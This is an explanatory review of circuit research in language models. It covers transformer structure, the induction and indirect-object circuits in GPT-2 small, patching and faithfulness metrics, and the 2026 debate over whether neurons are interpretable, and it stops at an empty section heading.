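# Circuits in language models: subgraphs found by analysis, and whether they are sparse, reused and formed in pretraining

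## What a circuit is, and what the architecture already contains

A circuit is a part of a trained neural network that researchers identify as responsible for a particular behaviour, such as repeating a name from earlier in a text or choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. The term belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out which algorithms a neural network carries out. Researchers first looked for circuits in networks that classify images. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) brought the approach to language models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) then represented the model as a graph of computing units and defined a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, a definition that much later work follows.

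Analysts find circuits in a language model after training, whereas engineers design electronic circuits before building them. According to much of the literature, circuits in language models are small relative to the whole model, their parts serve more than one behaviour, and they form while the model learns to predict text. Testing any of these claims first requires separating what engineers build, what training adds and what an analyst selects.

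### Architecture, weights and circuit

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied), and software splits the text into them before the model processes it. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, an optimisation procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next in a large body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would have received a slightly higher probability. The procedure contains no separate instruction about grammar, names or repetition.

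Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the information at each position separately. Engineers fix this architecture before training starts, including the number of layers, the number of heads per layer, the width of the blocks and how outputs combine. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that a lot of circuit research still relies on, has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP block.

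The weights are the numbers in the matrices that heads and MLP blocks multiply their inputs by. They usually start at random values, which training then adjusts. Before training, GPT-2 small already has all 144 of its heads, but it cannot complete a sentence.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual workflow for finding a circuit. Researchers observe a behaviour, assemble prompts that elicit it, choose a metric for how strongly the model shows it, and decide how finely to divide the network. Then they run experiments that remove connections until only those that matter to the metric remain, and these form the circuit. The model itself is unchanged. GPT-2 small's architecture includes a fourth head in its fifth layer, and the weights determine whether that head attends to the previous token. But the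 head's membership in the circuit for repeating names is an analyst's claim, which needs experimental support.

### The transformer as a graph

At every token position a transformer maintains a vector, that is, a list of numbers, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. It starts as the embedding of the token, a vector that the model looks up in a table. Each layer then adds to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update for layer ℓ as

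h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + MLP output(ℓ)

After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by one more matrix, the unembedding, to obtain the logits.

Addition has a consequence that is easy to miss. Write e for the embedding, a for an attention output and m for an MLP output. The vector that reaches layer 3 is then

h(2) = e + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2)

Every earlier output is still present as a term of the sum. A component in layer 3 reads the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix W, and multiplication distributes over addition, so the component receives We + Wa(1) + Wm(1) + Wa(2) + Wm(2). (Transformers also rescale the stream before each reading, which Elhage and colleagues set aside as a matter of scale.) A head in the first layer can therefore pass information straight to a head in the twelfth, bypassing the ten layers in between. Li and Subramani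 (2026) state the general rule in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that the output of any component can influence any downstream component. The model can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge from each node to every later node that could read its output.

These edges are possible connections, and the weights determine whether information travels along them. The later component's reading matrix may map the earlier component's output to almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues multiply the earlier component's writing matrix by the later one's reading matrix and treat the product as a "virtual weight" between the two. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works in only 64 or 128, so two heads can write to separate parts of the stream and never interact. A component's output stays in the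 stream unless a later component cancels it.

At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream, each with its own weight matrix. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and gives better matches higher attention weights. It then sums the values, weighted by attention, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream at the current position. The queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it moves. Elhage and colleagues call these two halves the QK circuit and the OV circuit, a narrower use of "circuit" than in Wang and colleagues.

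*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) counts 156 nodes (144 heads and 12 MLP blocks) and 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. There are so many edges because each head's query, key and value count as separate inputs, and each can receive the embedding and the output of every component in every earlier layer. As Conmy and colleagues point out, the running model keeps only the sum of these contributions. It doesn't compute each edge separately, so an analyst finds the edges by writing out the terms of the sum.

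Some newer models use more than one residual stream. Hyper-connections, described in *GHC* (2026), expand the residual state into several parallel streams, typically no more than four, and mix them between layers with a small matrix. Several recent large models use a simplified variant without the mixing. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) called the internal mechanisms of such models unexplored and released an open model for study. Almost all the circuit research discussed here is on single-stream models.

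### A worked example: the induction circuit

The best-understood circuit in language models completes repeated sequences. When token A is followed by B and A occurs again later in the text, the model predicts B. Conmy and colleagues use the example prompt "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". If the tokenizer splits the surname into "Durs" and "ley", then A is "Durs" and B is "ley". Two attention heads in different layers carry out this computation.

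1. At the position of "ley", a previous-token head attends one step back, to the first "Durs", and writes a copy of what it reads into the stream at "ley". The stream there now encodes two facts: the token is "ley", and the token before it was "Durs". The head does the same everywhere, so the position of "and" carries a trace of "ley".
2. At the last position, an induction head in a later layer forms its query from the current token, "Durs". It forms its keys from the traces that the previous-token head has left. The key at "ley" encodes "Durs" and matches the query, so the attention of the induction head lands on "ley".
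3. The value and output matrices of the induction head copy the token at that position. They write a vector into the stream at the end of the prompt that raises the logit of "ley".
4. The unembedding turns the stream into logits, and "ley" comes out as a likely continuation.

The shifted key is the decisive step. Elhage and colleagues call it K-composition, because the later head's keys incorporate the earlier head's output. A single layer cannot do this, because its key at "ley" could reflect only "ley" and its position, and nothing in it would match "Durs". A one-layer model can learn that certain tokens tend to follow others at a distance, but it cannot look up how a token was used earlier in the same text.

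Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a two-layer model without MLP blocks. They gave it a block of random tokens repeated three times. Statistics about which word usually follows which don't help on such input, yet the induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier occurrence. The researchers also examined the weights. If a head matches a token with itself and copies what it finds, the matrices for matching and copying should both have mostly positive eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions). The induction heads were at the extreme positive end for both. The researchers consider positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying, but not proof.

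*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) gives perhaps the clearest example of what the architecture supplies to a circuit and what training adds. The example is a transformer with two layers and one attention head in each, trained to name the label of an item from a list of item-label pairs. After training, a single band of large values dominated each weight matrix. In the first layer, the band made every position attend to the one before it. In the second layer, it made the head match on what the first head had retrieved, and the output matrix passed on the label that the second head had found. The architecture already contained both heads and the possible connection between them. Training produced the matrices that made the first a previous-token head and the second an induction head. Muşat and colleagues stress that an induction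 head is an ordinary head that has learned this mechanism. Its formation coincides with a sharp fall in the training loss.

Larger models contain many induction heads, so researchers need a definition that does not require reading the weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head as one that attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Copying single tokens is only the simplest form of induction. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads that copy whole words. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have repeated verbatim.

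### How analysts find the parts that matter

Few circuits can be identified from the weights alone, so analysts usually run the model, change a node's activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) and measure how the prediction changes.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a node's activation with an uninformative value. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero, noisy. Later components may rely on the node's average output as a constant, and zero ablation removes this constant along with the information. They therefore used mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes what varies between those prompts and keeps what they share, so the choice of reference set determines which information is removed.

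Activation patching makes the replacement more selective by taking the new value from another run of the same model. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The analyst runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one chosen activation with its saved counterpart and measures the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". If the logit for "Paris" rises, the patched node carries information about the landmark. Whatever the two prompts share, such as the language and the fact that the sentence concerns a place, stays constant. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate where the model represents the language.

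Patching can run in two directions. In noising, the analyst puts an activation from an altered ("corrupted") prompt into a run on the original prompt, to see what breaks the behaviour. In denoising, the analyst puts an activation from the original prompt into a run on the corrupted one, to see what restores it. Suppose node C is active only if both A and B are. Noising either A or B breaks C, but denoising A alone doesn't restore C, because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, noising A alone changes nothing, because B is still intact, and denoising A alone restores C. An analyst who patches in only one direction can therefore miss real parts of a circuit, and noising typically misses the redundant ones.

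Exact patching costs one run of the model per node. This is affordable for 156 components and prohibitive for several hundred thousand neurons. Attribution methods estimate all the effects at once. Let m be the metric and let a be the activation of a node. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the estimate as

estimated effect = (gradient of m with respect to a) × (a on the patch input − a on the clean input)

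The gradient measures how fast the metric changes for a tiny change in the activation, and the formula assumes that this rate stays the same over the whole distance. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) shows that, under this assumption, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.

The assumption fails where the metric curves. If m = a² and patching moves a from 1 to 3, the true change is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, half the true effect. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error to the quadratic term, which the linear estimate omits. The errors are also concentrated in a few components, with four accounting for 80% of the total in a GPT-2 example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026). Zhang, Zheng and Wang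 measured a few components exactly and corrected the others, which cut the error on single prompts by up to 26%.

Other remedies change the gradient itself. Integrated gradients averages it at several points between the two activations. Relevance patching, or RelP, computes it in a single backward pass through a version of the model whose nonlinear steps are frozen at their current values. Any attribution score is best used only to pick candidates, which are then tested by real interventions. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses RelP in this way to find neurons.

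### Scoring a circuit

Once an analyst has selected a subgraph, the next task is to show that it carries the behaviour. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, call a circuit faithful if one can ablate everything outside it without changing the model's behaviour on the task. Only this property, they argue, justifies studying the circuit in place of the full model. Marks and colleagues turned the idea into a ratio, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use it together with a companion measure, completeness:

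faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m(M) is the metric for the intact model, m(C) is its value after ablating everything except the circuit, m(M∖C) is its value after ablating only the circuit, and m(∅) is its value after ablating everything. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is 0, which means that none of the behaviour survives without the circuit.

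Suppose the prompt is "The keys to the cabinet" and the metric is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The intact model scores 4.0 and the fully ablated model scores 0.5, a difference of 3.5. The circuit alone scores 3.3, so its faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.8, which means it reproduces four fifths of that difference. Ablating only the circuit gives a score of 1.2, so its completeness is (1.2 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.2, which means one fifth of the difference remains without the circuit.

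The two scores need not add up to 1. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits in parallel, either of which can do the task. Each is perfectly faithful by itself, but an analyst who found only one would have missed half of the mechanism. Their completeness test is stricter than the ratio above. It requires that, for every subset of the circuit, performance be similar whether the subset is removed from the circuit or from the whole model. A circuit of 20 nodes has more than a million subsets, so in practice researchers can only sample them.

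Scores also depend on how the analyst runs the test. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a common protocol in which edges outside the circuit keep the values they had on a corrupted input, while edges inside it respond to the current input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) contrasts this with a more permissive variant, in which a component with at least one outgoing edge in the circuit sends its clean output along all its outgoing edges. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) replaces head outputs only at the position where the model makes its prediction, so everything computed at other positions stays intact. Its final set of 189 heads outperforms the intact model, which would mean a faithfulness greater than 1 on the ratio above. This can happen because some heads work against the correct answer, and ablation removes their effect.

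Papers frequently speak of necessity and sufficiency instead, and here readers should check the definitions. "Sufficient" has two meanings. For Li and Subramani, a circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour alone, with the rest of the model ablated. This is faithfulness under another name. Yao and colleagues leave the rest of the model running and swap the activations of the circuit between paired inputs. They let G stand for the average preference for the verb that fits the base sentence, in log probability, and define

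sufficiency = [G(base) − G(base, with the circuit's activations from the other sentence)] / [G(base) − G(other sentence)]

Suppose G is 3 on "The key to the cabinet" and −3 on "The keys to the cabinet". If transplanting the circuit's activations from the plural sentence into the singular one lowers G to −1.5, sufficiency is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, meaning that the transplant produces three quarters of the change in G that changing the noun would produce.

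A circuit can pass the swap test and fail the ablation test. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head carries "Nobel" forward, and a neuron combines it with "Peace" to raise the logit of "Prize". Patching the neuron alone restores the answer because its activation already reflects everything upstream. If the head and the embeddings were ablated, the neuron would lack the inputs it combines. The swap test therefore measures control over a behaviour, and a small part of the mechanism can have full control. Yao and colleagues chose the swap test for the practical reason that it is hard to say what the "rest of the model" should be when the candidate is a single head.

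Definitions of necessity vary less, but researchers still measure it differently. Yao and colleagues calculate the share of the preference that disappears under mean ablation of the circuit. Li and Subramani compare the accuracy lost by ablating the circuit with the accuracy lost by ablating an equally large random set of the same kinds of units. They need this baseline because removing any sizeable part of a network does some damage.

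### The choice of unit

All of these tests require a list of nodes, and the architecture does not determine which list to use. *MechRL* (2026) rightly calls the granularity of the graph a modelling choice. A coarse graph uses whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) as nodes. The five models in the main experiments of Li and Subramani have between 234 and 1,188 of these components. A finer graph uses neurons, the individual hidden units inside the MLP blocks, of which the same models have between 229,376 and 350,208. Analysts can also treat the same unit at different token positions as separate nodes, or go down to single weights. Marks and colleagues also use the word "neuron" for single coordinates of a block's output or of the residual stream, which behave differently from hidden units.

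Neurons have the advantage that they are simply there. Their drawback is that many respond to several unrelated things, a condition known as polysemanticity, so a neuron's place in a circuit may not reveal what it contributes. Many researchers therefore work with features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that stands for one property of the input, for instance that the subject is plural. To find features, Marks and colleagues train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector x as

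x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

The v's are the feature directions, the f's measure how strongly each feature is present (most are zero on any one input), b is a constant and ε is the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In their autoencoders, ε accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. The graph must therefore include the error terms as separate nodes, and nobody knows what they represent.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by encoding them in overlapping, almost orthogonal directions. For example, two neurons can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a nonlinearity that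 sets negative values to zero recovers the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are active together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both appear at half strength. The scheme therefore works best when features are rarely active at the same time, and it makes each neuron help represent more than one feature.

How much of this happens in real language models is less certain than the idea's popularity suggests. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks. It says that superposition probably carries over to real models, and that this is much less certain for the geometry. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that polysemantic neurons can have other causes. A model with enough dimensions can store its features in orthogonal directions that lie at an angle to the neurons, so that every neuron responds to several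 features even though the features don't overlap. No one has yet measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. An analyst who finds a neuron in two circuits therefore can't tell from this alone whether the circuits share a feature or only the neuron.

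## The view that circuits are real parts of the network, found after training

Many researchers who look for circuits think that a trained network already has parts with definite jobs, and that they find these parts much as an anatomist finds organs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues gave the classic statement of this view in *Zoom In* (2020). They had spent thousands of hours studying neurons, mainly in InceptionV1, a network that Google built in 2014 to recognise what is in a photograph.

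### Curves and cars in an image network

Olah and colleagues claimed that features, which are often single neurons, are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and that weights connect features to form circuits. They called their third claim universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They described all three claims as speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the other turned out to be badly wrong. Olah and colleagues also meant their claims partly as advice on how to study networks, which a researcher can usefully follow without believing that networks really consist of features and circuits.

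Their most thorough evidence concerns curve detectors, neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that each respond to curved edges in one orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels. Images the researchers generated to excite such a neuron contained curves, as did the photographs that excited it most. Artificial curves excited it too, but straight lines and sharp corners did not excite it strongly. When the researchers rotated a photograph, the neuron's response faded and the detector for the next orientation became active.

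That evidence concerns what a neuron responds to, but the researchers also studied the connections between neurons. InceptionV1 applies the same neuron at many places in an image, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, here five by five. In the grid between an early, cruder curve detector and a later one, the strong positive weights trace the shape of a curve. In later layers, neurons for circles and spirals take the curve detectors as input. Finally, the researchers set all the weights of curve detectors by hand, following their account of the mechanism, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the trained ones. That would be unlikely if the account were wrong. The copies aren't exact, though, and the trained neurons have many smaller weights whose role the researchers could not explain.

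The same pattern appears deeper in InceptionV1, where detectors for car windows, car bodies and wheels feed a car detector in the next layer. The window detector excites the car detector in the upper part of its field of view and inhibits it in the lower part. The wheel detector does the reverse, so the car detector responds best to windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues wrote that "you can literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights."

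They also reported that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several different things, which makes the weights between them hard to interpret. One such neuron, labelled 4e:55, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they stated explicitly that these had no subtle feature in common. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them covers 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider individually. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes this as a roadblock for the original project of analysing circuits neuron by neuron.

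### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

One way around this problem was to use attention heads, which are coarser units than features, as the nodes of the graph. In 2022, Wang and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small and traced how the model completes one kind of sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The opening clause names two people and the main clause repeats one of them as the giver, so the sentence should end with the other, "Mary", the indirect object.

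The researchers generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. This logit difference is the metric for most of what follows.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and writing down the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in seven classes that together implement this procedure. The table lists them in the order that information passes through them.

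| Class | Heads | Position in the example | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went", after the first "John" | Copy the information that the token before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Second "John" | Produce the same signal by another route, through the trace left at "went" |
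| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Final "to" | Pick up the signal and turn the attention of the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | 3 | Final "to" | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover heads | 2 | Final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover heads | 8 | Final "to" | Copy the remaining name if the regular name movers are out of action |

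The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, the repeated name. Induction heads would ordinarily predict "went" after the second "John", because "went" followed the first. Surprisingly, this circuit instead uses the pointer back to the first "John" in their output, so knowing what a head usually does isn't enough to know what it does here.

The researchers worked backward from the logits to find the heads. They used path patching, a narrower form of activation patching that replaces a head's output only along chosen paths. The replacement values came from the same sentence with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes the repeated name. When they patched each head's direct path to the logits, only a few heads in the last layers made much difference. Patching three of them cut the lead sharply, and patching two others increased it.

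The three helpful heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they multiplied the model's early representation of a name by a head's value and output matrices and converted the result to logits. For the three helpful heads, the name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of samples, compared with under 20% for an average head. The two harmful heads did the opposite just as reliably. The researchers speculate that these two make the model's predictions less confident, since confident wrong predictions incur a high loss in training.

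Then they patched the paths into the name movers' queries, found the four S-inhibition heads, and continued backwards from there. Ablating all three name movers, the heads that write the answer, unexpectedly shrank the lead by only about 5%, because the backup heads took over. An analyst who ablates parts of a network may therefore be studying a mechanism that was not active before the ablation.

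With every head outside the circuit mean-ablated, the lead was 3.10 instead of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it. (This faithfulness score compares the two leads directly, without subtracting a baseline for the fully ablated model.) When Wang and colleagues tested completeness, removing random subsets or whole classes of heads did similar damage to the circuit and to the whole model. But a search for the worst cases found mixed sets of heads whose removal made the two leads differ by as much as 3.09, almost the size of the original lead. The circuit did clearly better than a simpler one that was also faithful, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it fails the hardest tests. The full model evidently has other ways of doing the task that the 26 heads do not cover.

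They also left all twelve MLP blocks running. Ablating any single block after the first did little harm, but ablating all the later blocks together made the model unable to do the task. The circuit is thus an account of how information about names moves between positions, and it relies on MLP computation that it does not describe. Its relative size also depends on what is counted as a node. The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but the researchers count each head at each token position separately, which makes the circuit 1.1% of the total.

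To the researchers' knowledge, this was then the largest end-to-end attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model. The sentence type has since become a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it on GPT-2 small, partly because researchers can check new findings against a known circuit.

### From the experiments to the claim

The case for calling such circuits real is that several observations are most simply explained if the parts existed before anyone looked for them. Nobody specified a curve detector or a name mover, and neither is part of the training objective, so the analyst cannot simply be recovering an engineer's design. Intervening on the parts changes the network's behaviour in the ways the analyst predicts. Similar parts also appear in networks that different people trained separately, which would be strange if the parts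 only reflected how one group divided up one network.

These observations support different claims, some more strongly than others. The absence of a designer means that the structure was not designed, but an analyst can still impose a pattern on an undesigned object. Interventions and tests on the weights are strong evidence about individual heads. For example, the 95% copying score is computed from a head's own matrices, so it does not depend on where an analyst draws the circuit's boundary. The evidence for the boundary is weaker, as the worst-case sets of heads show, and other researchers have found that different methods can yield different circuits for the same behaviour.

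Universality had the least evidence behind it in 2020. Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully, and a few other low-level features recurred across architectures. This is good evidence that curve detectors are universal, but little evidence about whether circuits for cars are. In language models the best example is the induction head, which researchers have found in models of many sizes. But a recurring type of head is a weaker finding than a recurring circuit, because two models may both contain induction heads and still identify indirect objects in different ways.

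### The dispute over "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Polysemantic neurons remained the main obstacle to this view, and much of the field responded by training sparse autoencoders to extract features. On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, one of the original researchers, said that the obstacle had been largely a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay on the website of the AI start-up Goodfire, Cammarata argues that "a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks". If this is right, researchers could study neurons and their connections directly, without first training a second network to untangle them. Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

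It begins with the old examples, among them neuron 4e:55. Cammarata looked again at the images that excite it and concluded that their common feature is a pointed, V-shaped outline. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds V-shaped flames to the list and reports that rounded shapes inhibit the neuron. Pool tables and flames support the new reading, because a detector of cats and cars shouldn't respond to them. But the 2020 visualisations also showed eyes, whiskers and furry legs, which a V shape alone doesn't explain. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision of 30 October made the more modest claim that the neuron does detect cats and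 cars, and that the V shape connects them.

Cammarata attributes most remaining cases of apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns to respond to new inputs related to those it already detects. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would call the neuron's inputs unrelated. Superposition, by contrast, would put unrelated features in the same neuron because the network has too few neurons to give each feature its own.

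The essay's best experimental evidence comes from small networks, where the two explanations make different predictions. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements introduced since 2014, keeping the size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated features together, the smallest networks should have had the most mixed neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds. These results are a serious problem for superposition as an account of InceptionV1, but they don't settle the matter for language models, which learn a far greater variety of things.

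Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata looked at a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a more recent open-weight model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's range, since neurons in such models can take large values on both sides.

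### Why 1.7% did not become 90%

Reports of the essay often compare these figures with a much lower one from 2023, when a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. The blogger thezvi, whose post *I Can See Everything* is otherwise favourable to the work, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

The 90% figure is for a different model and counts poles. A neuron that responds to one thing when positive and to something unrelated when negative has two clean poles, although an older definition would call it polysemantic. The 70% figure is for the same model as the 1.7%, so it is the better comparison. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is too small to explain the gap. The two figures come from different tests. In 2023, a language model wrote a description of each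 neuron, and software simulated the neuron's activations from the description alone. A neuron counted as interpretable if the simulation matched its real activations closely enough. The 1.7%, which Cammarata calls the result of "our most generous measure", therefore depended on the quality of the descriptions and the simulator as well as on the neurons. The newer figures are based on judgements that a neuron has one main meaning. That standard is easier to meet, because a neuron can have one main meaning even if nobody has described it precisely enough to predict when it will fire.

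That judgement also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines, which could be counted as one meaning or three. If only strong activations count, the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures rises to about 97% in the small sets that Cammarata examined more closely.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected to this looseness. IBTimes UK reports that Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thought several of the essay's own examples still looked polysemantic. Nanda's other objection, which Hindustan Times describes, was that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, and that a neuron for pointed objects could do something dangerous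 in combination with another harmless-looking one. This objection would stand even if the percentages were right. Others were harsher, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

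In the essay, Cammarata anticipates part of the objection about definitions, conceding that the percentages change with the thresholds. Cammarata considers a single score unimportant because the real issue is why several things share a neuron. If they share it because they are related, an analyst can work with the neuron as it is. On completeness, Cammarata argues in passages quoted by thezvi that each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, so mapping a whole network might be easier than mapping only the part of interest. Cammarata calls the strongest version of this hope highly speculative.

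*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, gave a more substantial answer on 10 November. It returned to testing descriptions by prediction, as in 2023. Automated research agents wrote descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and a second model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, though harder comparisons are possible. In a stricter test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, relative to the most that such a replacement could undo. The researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

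Tigges and colleagues also ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. The weak activations that make neurons look messy therefore contribute little to ordinary prediction. This partly answers Nanda's first objection. It doesn't answer the second, because losing a behaviour that occurs once in a million passages would hardly change the average loss on ordinary text.

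Support for readable neurons has also come from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on unrelated questions about a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, but in both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still do different things on different occasions, so this figure is compatible with a good deal of polysemanticity in the older sense.

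### Readable neurons and readable circuits

Circuits would not necessarily be readable even if neurons were. A claim about a neuron describes what activates it and what it adds to the residual stream. A list of these descriptions for every neuron would still leave out what a claim about a circuit must establish, which is which units pass information to which and whether the chosen set accounts for the behaviour.

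Readable neurons would help, because if two neurons had one meaning each instead of five, there would be one possible connection between their meanings instead of 25. Readable neurons also make it reasonable to draw circuits in neurons, and Arora and colleagues found that these circuits can be as sparse as those drawn in autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) adds evidence from intervention. It reports that adding the output of selected neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. But controlling a behaviour does not show how the model normally produces it. A circuit may also have too many parts to follow. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though those neurons generally stand for related concepts.

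The findings about the indirect-object circuit also depend little on whether individual neurons are interpretable. The circuit consists of attention heads, while most of the recent argument is about neurons in MLP blocks. Whether those neurons each respond to one feature or to several unrelated ones, the name-mover heads would still copy names, and the circuit would still fail its hardest completeness tests.

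Researchers could tell what the neurons in the 2020 car detector circuit responded to, but they still got the circuit wrong. Olah and colleagues saw that the car neuron connected strongly to several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons from which later layers could recover it. The example introduced the idea of superposition to the field. But the researchers had not established that anything later in the network used this combination, and Cammarata found that nothing did when he returned to the circuit.

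## The view that a circuit depends on the task, the unit and the test

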